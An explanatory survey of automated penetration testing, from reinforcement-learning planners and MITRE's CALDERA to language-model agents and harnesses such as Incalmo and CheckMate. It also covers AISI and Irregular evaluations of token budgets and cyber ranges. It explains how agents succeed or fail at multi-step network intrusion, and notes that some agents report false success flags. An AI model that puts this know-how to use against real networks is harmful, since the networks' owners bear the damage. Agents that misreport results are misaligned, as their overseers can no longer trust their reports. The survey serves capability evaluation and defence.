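The main experiments used three network layouts, each with 16 machines, two of which held valuable data, and five services that an attacker could exploit. For each machine, the program recorded whether it controlled the machine, whether it could reach it, and whether each service was present, absent or unknown. That allows 2 × 2 × 3^5 = 972 descriptions of one machine and about 6 × 10^47 of the whole network. Three learning algorithms nevertheless found attacks close to the best possible on every layout within two minutes of training.

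But the tasks were fairly easy. A program that chose actions at random reached both valuable machines in 97% of runs on the simplest layout, and in 40% and 53% of runs on the other two. Learning mostly made the attacks shorter. On the simplest layout, judging by the rewards, the random program needed 69 actions in its best run, while trained programs needed as few as 3.

With the same two minutes of training, two of the algorithms declined rapidly on networks of more than 18 machines. The third maintained its performance on networks of up to 33 machines but did worse than random choice at 43. More training might have raised these limits, since two minutes on a laptop is very little computation.

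It is less clear that more training would have prepared the programs for a real network. Schwartz tested each program on the same network it had practised on, and each knew the layout from the start. A real attacker cannot rehearse thousands of times on its target, so it would have to learn on other networks, and the lessons would carry over only if those networks resembled the target closely enough. Schwartz did not test this, and concluded that the field needed more faithful simulators before anyone could use such programs commercially. Work on this has continued. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), for instance, evaluates learned strategies for attackers who see only part of the network.

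Practising on real software is much slower than practising in simulation. Schwartz's simulator ran at least 17,000 actions per second, even when simulating a network of 480 machines. Between two virtual machines, a simple scan took a quarter of a second and an exploit took 3 to 5 seconds. A million exploit attempts would take about a minute in the simulator and about 46 days on the virtual machines.

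### An automated attacker on live machines

The American non-profit research organisation MITRE built CALDERA, an automated attacker that acts on working computers. It imitates an intruder who has already broken into one machine. According to MITRE's *Adversary Emulation and Red Teaming*, it works inside company networks that run Windows and plans from a pre-configured model of the attacker. Applebaum, Miller and colleagues (2016) introduced its planner in *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* and tested it in simulation. They report that organisations also used CALDERA to find weaknesses and train defenders.

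In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), Miller, Alford and colleagues argue that earlier planners had misunderstood the attacker's uncertainty. An attacker can list the possible results of an exploit before trying it, because it either works or doesn't. But an attacker who collects the login details stored on a machine may find accounts it didn't know existed, and nobody can list those in advance. Miller and colleagues call this "unbounded uncertainty". In their model, the attacker has the full set of actions, the starting facts and the goal, but at each step it knows of only some of the propositions that describe the network. A POMDP of the kind Sarraute and colleagues used doesn't solve this, because its builder has to write down all the possible states beforehand.

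CALDERA therefore replans after every action. It works out which actions are currently possible, builds and scores a set of plans, carries out only the first action of the best one, and checks the result before repeating the process. A plan's score is the sum of R(aᵢ)/i, where R(aᵢ) is the reward for the action at position i. An action with a reward of 6 adds 6 to the score if it comes first but only 2 if it comes third, so plans score higher when their high-reward actions come early.

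The researchers tried several ways of building the plans. One version invented a complete network consistent with what the attacker knew and planned an attack on it. It repeated this for many invented networks, then chose the action that most often came out best. In simulation it beat both a fixed sequence of actions and a method that didn't look ahead. It was impractical on real machines because CALDERA's records described 15 kinds of object, each with several fields, and the planner would have had to guess how many programs were running on unseen machines and what each one looked like. Its errors increased as it guessed more. A version that made only small, rule-based guesses did better in simulation but was still too slow for CALDERA's full records.

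The version that went into CALDERA did much less. To plan beyond a scan for other machines, it adds one placeholder machine to its records and continues planning. It explores every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, skipping repeated actions and those with identical effects. Miller and colleagues report that this fully compromised laboratory networks, although they ran no rigorous trials. They also say it pursued no specific goal, such as reaching a particular machine, and that the search exploded as plans and networks grew. On live machines, simple planning with frequent observation was more practical than elaborate planning about an imagined network.

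### What more computation could have fixed

More computation would have helped most directly with search, but the gain would have been limited. If CALDERA can take 20 actions at each step, looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by 20, so a thousand times more computation adds between two and three steps. Sarraute and colleagues gained far more by using the structure of networks, which let their planner handle about a hundred machines instead of six on an ordinary computer. When the planner had a full description of the network, as in the work of Boddy and of Lucangeli Obes, search was already fast enough.

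More compute partly solves the problem of slow actions. An organisation can run many copies of a practice network at once, and a hundred copies would cut the 46 days of exploit attempts to about 11 hours. But an attacker has only one real target, so they can't shorten the wait this way, and each action changes what is possible next.

When an attacker doesn't know how a network is configured, computation can help decide what to find out, as the POMDP did by comparing a scan's drawbacks with its likely benefit. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues suggested a less computationally demanding method, in which a program fills in a missing fact with a guess, runs the planner to find an attack that relies on it, and tests the guess by trying the attack. Both methods get their information by acting on the network, because planning alone can't reveal an account that the attacker hasn't discovered.

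A planner needs definite facts in its own vocabulary, so messy output from tools has to be interpreted first. A scan for a machine's operating system typically returns a list of possible versions, as Hoffmann notes. Vulnerability scanners sometimes report weaknesses that aren't there. Someone has to write a translator for each tool and decide how it should handle ambiguous results. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues avoided much of this work by taking all their information from a single framework, but an attacker on an unfamiliar network can't count on such consistency. If a translator misinterprets the output, a faster planner would reach the wrong conclusion sooner without correcting the error.

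The most serious limit was the hand-written action model, which more search could not have fixed. A planner can only combine the actions it is given. When other researchers wanted CALDERA to use new techniques, they had to write code for each one, though the planner itself needed no further changes. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) presents a planner for attackers who have already gained access, and its action model still comes from the researchers' own analysis of how such attackers behave. Others have begun to use language models for this work. *CVE2AP*, for example, uses them to write attack paths in PDDL.

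## What do language models add to planning, and where do their agents fail?

The older planners needed people to write the action model, turn the output of tools into definite facts, and often type in the commands. A language model can do some of each job. But it plans badly over many steps, so researchers have given agents back some of the older structure, such as external memory, attack graphs and even a classical planner. If structure alone turns a weak agent into a strong one, the agent probably lacked organised search. But the added software often contains a good deal of expert knowledge too, which could also explain the improvement.

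### What the models supply

A model's training text includes software manuals, security advisories and accounts of past attacks, so it can suggest moves against systems that nobody has described to it. Anthropic reports that in tests its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, recognised the application on a server from the results of a network scan. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), it also instantly recognised a published vulnerability. A planner would have needed an entry for that application in its action model and a translator for the scan results.

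Models can also read untidy output. Wang, Shi and colleagues used this ability to extend a classical planner in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025). Their system, CheckMate, leaves the effects of a scan or an exploit blank until the action has run. A language model then reads the output and turns it into facts for the planner. If the attacker finds an account that nobody could have listed in advance, CheckMate adds it to the state.

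Finally, models write their own commands and short programs, so they can propose moves without a hand-written list. A specialist could have listed most of these moves, so they are not necessarily inventions. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often wrote its own scripts when established tools would have covered more in less time.

Wang and colleagues report that models often missed hints such as the form of a web address, which can tell an experienced tester what software runs a site. Models may also know about a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 penetration-testing agents and two general coding agents on web-security challenges. In one challenge built on a published vulnerability, about 57% of runs identified the vulnerability but failed to produce a working attack.

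### Why agents fail

Deng and colleagues tested five systems that use language models for penetration testing, chosen from 28 published between 2023 and 2025. The tests included 104 web challenges, most of which take one to three steps, and 13 practice machines. The hardest test was a network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps. They ran every system with GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). No combination of system and model took over more than two of the five Windows machines.

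Two of the researchers then read the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and classified the failures.

| Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning and memory failures** | **58%** |
| Forgetting earlier discoveries | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
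| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Completing single steps but not joining them up | 12% |

The researchers classified a failure as a capability gap if the agent described the right approach but couldn't carry it out, and as a planning or memory failure if the agent had already used the necessary tools successfully in the same run. Better tools and documentation often fix capability gaps. Giving one system the documentation it lacked raised its success rate on the web challenges from 27% to 38%.

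The share of failures that better tools fix depends on the length of the task. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on the web challenges, but 79% of failures on the five-machine network persisted whatever tools the agent had.

The 58% overstates the share of failures due to poor search. Forgetting an earlier discovery is a failure of record-keeping, and an agent can fail to connect its steps for the same reason. Only early commitment and poor balance, which together make up 28% of failures, are clearly about where to look next. The test for whether an agent had adequate tools and knowledge is also rather weak. An agent that used a tool correctly an hour ago may still lack the idea it needs now, and the record would look like aimless wandering whether it lacked the idea or searched poorly.

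Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, found similar problems in larger networks. They gave models an expert-written prompt and let them type commands directly. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the commands were unrelated to any step the attack required. The models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Command output also accumulated in the models' context. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

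Some failures fit neither of Deng's categories well. Web challenges usually hide a "flag", a string that proves success, and Peng and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 specialised agents reported a false flag at least once. Stronger models did not eliminate the problem. In planning terms, the goal test is faulty, so a longer search won't help once the agent has accepted a false flag. Agents can also fail because they react too slowly. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on intercepting traffic between two machines, and all six failed every time. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' inability to react within fractions of a second.

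### Giving agents a memory and a sense of difficulty

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to agents' inability to estimate whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30. Their new agent estimates each path's difficulty from the number of steps that seem to remain, the strength of the evidence, the amount of text already in the model's context, and the success rate so far on that path. It gathers more information when a path looks hard, attacks when it looks easy, and drops paths that stay hard after several attempts.

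A language model estimates the number of remaining steps. In a pilot study, its estimates were off by an average of 4.2 steps, which is a lot when an attack takes five to ten. But it ranked paths fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between estimated and true order, so the agent uses only the ranking. There is better evidence for the signal that tracks how full the model's context window is. In a test of three models from 2024, the models followed instructions with over 90% accuracy until the context window was 40% full. Accuracy fell to 78% at 60% full and to 61% at 80%.

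According to Deng and colleagues, the difficulty estimate cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability failures unchanged. This probably means that, of every 100 runs that failed without the estimate, 42 still fail for lack of capability, 27 fail because of poor planning or memory, and 31 now succeed. These figures call for some caution because the paper reports the drop only in its introduction, without a supporting table.

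The paper gives more detail about the effects of adding the agent's parts one at a time. The researchers used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with extended reasoning on.

| Agent | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken, of 13 | Networked machines taken, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and a search tree as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
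| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped more than search or memory on the web challenges, but they added nothing on the network, where search and memory each let the agent take one more machine. That is a small difference, although the complete agent took the same four machines in all three trials. On the practice machines, it explored about 8 paths and went 5 steps down a path before switching, whereas an older agent by some of the same researchers explored about 3 paths and switched after 12 steps.

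Wang and colleagues went further with CheckMate, which gives most of the planning to a classical planner. At each step, the planner works out which actions are possible, a language model picks one and carries it out, and the results update the state. On 120 vulnerable applications, CheckMate improved the success rate by more than 20% over Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time, partly because the planner doesn't have to write out its reasoning. It was also more consistent than Claude Code, which failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks consistently in three attempts.

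An agent can also keep its discoveries in an external graph without using a classical planner. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Intentest, which stores verified facts as nodes and possible directions to explore as edges. On web challenges, its success rate was about 44 percentage points higher than that of the best competing system. A module that predicts which direction to try next cut the number of rounds by about 33% on medium tasks and 48% on hard ones, but the agent could solve exactly the same tasks without it. This is the result we should expect if the module improves the order in which the agent tries known moves.

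### Letting other software carry out the moves

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real breaches, and gave each system five attempts at each network. Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one valuable target in 3 of the 40 networks when it typed its own commands. With a toolkit called Incalmo, which changed what the model had to decide, it did so in 37.

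With Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, looking for information, and copying data out. Ordinary programs without a language model then carry out each task. Incalmo also records what the attacker has discovered and can build an attack graph from that record by brute-force search, which the researchers found fast enough for networks of hundreds of machines.

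These figures come from the latest version of the study, from November 2025. An earlier version covered only ten networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, reported that models with Incalmo fully compromised five of them and partly compromised four. The newer headline figure sets a low bar for success, since capturing one valuable target in one of five attempts is enough. Incalmo captured every target in only 9 of the 40 networks. All the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending the networks.

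To find out what made the difference, Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo.

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete | Success in 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| Model can't consult the record or the attack graph | Success in 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| Model gets 19 smaller predefined tasks instead of the five large ones | No success in any of 10 networks, with any of 10 models |
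| Language models carry out all five tasks | No success in any of 3 networks |

The attack graph and the record helped, but the high-level tasks helped far more. One simple explanation is that they leave the agent fewer decisions. Suppose an intrusion takes ten tasks of five commands each, and an agent makes the right choice 95% of the time but can't recover from a mistake. If it chooses every command, it makes 50 choices and succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If it chooses only the tasks, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A lack of exploits can't fully explain why the high-level tasks helped so much, because the 19 smaller tasks mirrored the library that the high-level tasks drew on.

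Fewer decisions mean less search, which favours the search hypothesis. But an expert made the other decisions beforehand, when writing the programs that carry out each task. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tooling specifically for these scenarios, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks.

Language models could carry out some of the tasks. When a model replaced only the program for moving between machines, the agent still succeeded in all three networks. It failed when models carried out every task, which suggests that small errors accumulated. But the researchers allowed each model only ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have changed the result.

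The remaining failures involved judgement. In the three networks where Incalmo never succeeded, the attacker had to scan again from inside, and the models didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan from a new position could show different machines. In many other runs, the model could have used the attack graph to search for further paths but didn't.

### Booz Allen's index

In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier*, which contains what looks like the most dramatic evidence that harnesses matter. The report ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, without extra tools or software to guide it. The index averages two scores, one for progress through an intrusion into a company network and one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software.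 Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13, but the report says that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness.

The published scores don't support The Next Web's description of this as a 67-point gap "closed by plumbing", in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Sonnet 5's index of 13 is the average of 27 for intrusion and 0 for finding vulnerabilities. If the harness had only raised Sonnet 5's intrusion score to Mythos's 86, Sonnet 5's index would have been 43, enough for fourth place. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness and doesn't describe the harness, so the result can't show whether the harness supplied memory, search or ready-made attacks.

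The vulnerability test suggests a limit to what organisation can do, although the report's account of it is confusing. Booz Allen says that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 received an overall vulnerability score of zero. It also says that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One of them analysed the right component and then dismissed it as safe. But the same paragraph says that Anthropic's leading models identified the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web article suggests that the zero may reflect how the test was scored rather than the result of every attempt.

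Booz Allen (2026) also has a commercial interest in the subject. On the day it released the report, it launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. The harness result could still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want the missing figures.

### Better models need less help

Deng and colleagues argue that many harnesses compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Their five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best system therefore solved 44% more challenges than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% more with GPT-5.

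In percentage points, though, the gap only shrank from 12 to 9. When the researchers reran four of the five systems with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, they scored from 50% to 61%, a gap of 11 points. The researchers' new agent reached 85% with the same model. Older harnesses now perform somewhat more alike, but a better one can still improve results substantially.

A poor harness can also make an agent perform worse. Two general coding agents that Peng and colleagues tested with only simple prompts scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the 13 specialised agents. Six of the specialised agents had knowledge bases, and three of those improved when the researchers removed the knowledge base, including one that rose from 42 to 57. The knowledge bases often returned material that didn't match the target, which led the agent to pursue the wrong weakness.

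Newer models have also begun to work without the toolkits that earlier models needed. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five attempts on one network, though it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of nine networks. By October 2026, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded its index to 30 models, and the new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control of the test network in every attempt without a harness. The best models now seem to keep track of an intrusion themselves, which outside software had to do for earlier models.

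### Was organised search the bottleneck?

An agent's success with a harness suggests that the agent lacked organised search, but only if the harness just stores the agent's own discoveries or helps it choose between paths. If the harness supplies attacks, the agent's success doesn't support that conclusion.

By that standard, the best evidence for the search hypothesis comes from Deng and colleagues' five-machine network, where adding tools made no difference but adding search and memory doubled the number of machines taken over. It isn't a pure test, because the researchers added the tools first, so the table doesn't show whether better search would have helped an agent without them. People also built some expertise into the difficulty estimate when they decided how to weight each kind of evidence, though that expertise is fairly general and doesn't tell the agent how to attack any particular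 system.

The other cases are more mixed. Wang and colleagues credit CheckMate's gains to both its planning and its predefined actions, which include specialised tools that Claude Code rarely used. Most of Incalmo's advantage came from its high-level tasks, which both supply expert knowledge and reduce the search, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The contributions of the model and the harness also don't simply add up, because a harness can't organise moves that the model is unable to make, and a poor harness can waste the moves of a capable model. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 together beat every earlier system in the comparison. But when Wang and colleagues tried Sonnet 4.5 in a different harness, and Claude Code with a weaker model, o4-mini, neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness on a single task.

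On networks with known weaknesses, disorganised search and poor memory account for much of what held back the models of 2024 and 2025, and unreliable execution accounts for much of the rest. Unfamiliar systems pose a different problem. The only practice machine that Deng and colleagues' agent failed to beat used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent tried three times, its estimate of the difficulty rose, and it abandoned the path, as it was designed to do. Repeated failure looks the same whether a path is long or needs an idea that the model doesn't have, so the agent couldn't tell from the estimate that it should stay on this path.

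## How far does a larger token budget go, and can it replace a better model?

An evaluator can give a stuck agent many more tokens than usual to try to find out whether it needs more time or a new idea. AISI and Irregular did this with models from 2025 and found that the newer ones kept solving tasks long after most tests would have stopped them. Comparisons of different models on equal budgets suggest that an attacker can make up for a mediocre model with a large budget only up to a point.

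### From 2 million tokens to 50 million

According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed a result until late 2025, because models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. In the joint study, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models from before November 2025 and models from that month on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. Both used compaction or something similar.

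Success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were never solved at 10 million tokens but were solved at least once at 50 million. Both generations of models gained from the larger budgets, but the newer models gained more.

Logarithmic growth is slower than it looks on a chart, because each doubling of the token budget adds only the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. If the trend continued, another 20 points would take 3.7 more doublings and a budget of about 650 million tokens. That is about 600 million extra tokens, compared with 48 million for the gain from 5% to 30%.

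AISI says the study's samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates, and that it can't exactly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The models also had help that a real attacker might lack. McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's data on security tasks, report that the software gave each model feedback on whether it had completed the task. A model that accepted a false flag would have been corrected and kept going, which makes extra tokens more useful than they would be without that feedback.

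McFadyen and colleagues also looked at what the newer models were doing better. They separated three kinds of improvement:

| Improvement | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Reach | The share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts |
| Reliability | How often it solves the tasks within its reach |
| Efficiency | How many output tokens it needs to solve them |

Ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 were tested on 71 security tasks. Newer models did better in all three ways, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. Older models with 50 million tokens failed on tasks that newer models solved with the same budget, which suggests that the amount of exploration per token depends on the model. But all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the older ones might have solved some of those tasks with more tokens. AISI also reports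 that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### What a success costs

An attacker who can retry cares less about the success rate than about the total cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of its tests, involving the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded only 1.7% of the time, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost only about $224.

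The cost per success depends on when the evaluator stops attempts that haven't yet succeeded. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts at a task, each costing $1 per 5 million tokens and ending as soon as it succeeds. Ten attempts succeed at 10 million tokens, another 20 at 20 million, and two more at 50 million.

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $100 | 0 | – |
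| 10 million | $200 | 10 | $20 |
| 20 million | $380 | 30 | $12.67 |
| 50 million | $800 | 32 | $25 |

With a low limit, the evaluator pays for attempts that are cut off before they can finish. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 million tokens adds $180 and 20 successes, or $9 each, which lowers the average cost per success. Raising it again to 50 million adds $420 and only two successes, or $210 each. By then, most of the remaining attempts are making no progress, likely because the model has made a fatal mistake, followed a fruitless path, or met a problem it can't solve with any amount of computation, according to AISI. On their difficult tasks, both organisations found that the average cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

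Failed attempts can account for nearly all of the cost. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to move between machines and exploit a recently published vulnerability. It succeeded 4.16% of the time, at an average of $40.18 per attempt and $965 per success, although a successful attempt cost $7.15. One success in 24 attempts would give that rate. If that is what happened, stopping every attempt at $7.15 would have cut the cost per success to at most $172. But nobody knows in advance where to stop, and a limit that low would miss any success that costs more.

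The metric is undefined when every attempt fails. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign that the task is beyond the model's ability, but adds that stopping after $2 is much weaker evidence of this than stopping after $10,000. Ten failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because an agent with a 26% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The metric also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, but an attempt that alerts a defender may close the attack path permanently.

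### How many months of progress a budget is worth

AISI also measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, here 80%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

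AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, while acknowledging that it understates what the models can do. Later it published estimates for a larger budget as well:

| | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Best models at the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

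With 20 times the tokens, the best models' horizon grew sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that equals roughly 13 months of model progress. The weaker model with 50 million tokens also has a longer horizon than the best models with 2.5 million, so on this measure a larger budget can replace a better model.

The weaker model needs proportionally more tokens to match the best models as tasks get longer. If its horizon grows evenly on a logarithmic scale, it needs about 16 million tokens to match their 2 hours, which is 6 times as many as they use. It would need about 400 million to match their 14 hours, or 8 times as many, and this assumes that its horizon keeps growing well beyond the tested range. For models from the previous year, AISI found that the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An attacker who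 stays with an old model therefore falls behind faster when everyone has a large token budget.

I would not lean on the longest horizons, though.

The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

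### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether models can combine skills, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections called subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

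AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

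With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. If nine completions fell at random among 20 attempts, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from a small gain in reliability at each step. An agent that gets past each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time will complete the range 30% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 98.4% doubles the completion rate to 60%. Actual steps differ in difficulty, but a slightly more reliable model can still look far more capable on a long task.

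On the second range, Cooling Tower, the improvement came from a better version of the model and is harder to attribute to luck. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

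Budget also matters on The Last Ones, since AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on the range, including the newer checkpoint. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

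Their definition of levelling off is strict. Between half the budget and the full budget, the score must grow at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step range, that allows an average gain of less than a tenth of a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. With ten attempts or fewer, one extra step in one attempt would exceed that limit, so none of the attempts by Sonnet 4.5 or the newer Mythos Preview can have got any further in the second half of the budget.

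For Mythos Preview, part of the explanation is that attempts that reached step 32 had already finished. The model completed the same network in other attempts, so the unfinished ones had probably gone wrong somewhere, and starting again would have been a better use of tokens than continuing. At a 60% completion rate per attempt, two independent attempts have an 84% chance of at least one completion. Starting again is much less likely to help Sonnet 4.5, which never came close to finishing.

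### Different models on the same budget

Evaluators have since run many models on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens, including several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested a third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

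| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Attempts completed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

If each token produced the same amount of progress, these models would have reached roughly the same step. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

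AISI warns that a model may stall like this either because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. There is some evidence for each explanation.

GLM-5.2's other results suggest that its weakness is planning. On AISI's narrow tasks it performs about as well as Opus 4.6, but on the ranges it only matches the older Opus 4.5. It has the individual skills but presumably has trouble combining them over long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributes the remaining gap for open-weight models in general less to basic security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios but never finished one, whereas Kimi K3 kept better track of its progress and did finish.

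Evidence from exploit development points the other way. CAISI gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never did. These tasks don't involve finding a way through a network, so poor planning across many machines can't explain the difference. But developing an exploit can itself be a long job, so the result doesn't fully separate skill from persistence.

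Both explanations count against the view that a weaker model just needs more tokens, but only one is about reasoning in the sense of having better ideas. If GLM-5.2 stalls because it loses track of what it has found, a better harness might help it progress again, as external memory did for Deng and colleagues' agent. Nobody has published a test of this on The Last Ones.

### Does security go to the highest bidder?

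AISI's first results on Mythos Preview set off an argument about what attackers and defenders should expect. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig called finding exploits a clearly defined search problem with answers that a program can check, which makes it a good problem for "throwing millions of tokens at". Breunig noted that models on The Last Ones kept improving up to 100 million tokens and concluded that defenders must spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers spend exploiting them. Proof of work secures some cryptocurrencies by making computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, so cleverness doesn't help and whoever makes more guesses usually wins.

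Breunig argued that, as a result, widely used open-source software could become safer than software a company writes for itself, because many companies can share the cost of checking it. Breunig also argued that software development would gain a separate hardening phase, in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses are guaranteed to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, because every guess has some chance of being right. A model that examines the same code repeatedly takes different paths at first but eventually runs out of meaningfully different ones. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence rather than the number of samples.

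Sanfilippo's example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Recognising it requires combining several facts about the code, some of which look harmless individually. In Sanfilippo's informal trials, weak models sometimes reported one of these facts, but only because it resembled a common kind of bug, and they couldn't explain how it combined with the others. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still didn't understand the flaw. Other people had said that weak models could find it, but Sanfilippo disputed this and invited readers to try it themselves.

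Breunig and Sanfilippo in effect disagree about *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is above zero, enough attempts will bring the chance of at least one success as close to 1 as the attacker likes. Breunig's argument holds only if *p* is above zero for most models and targets. Sanfilippo argues that for some models and some bugs *p* is zero, or too small to matter in practice.

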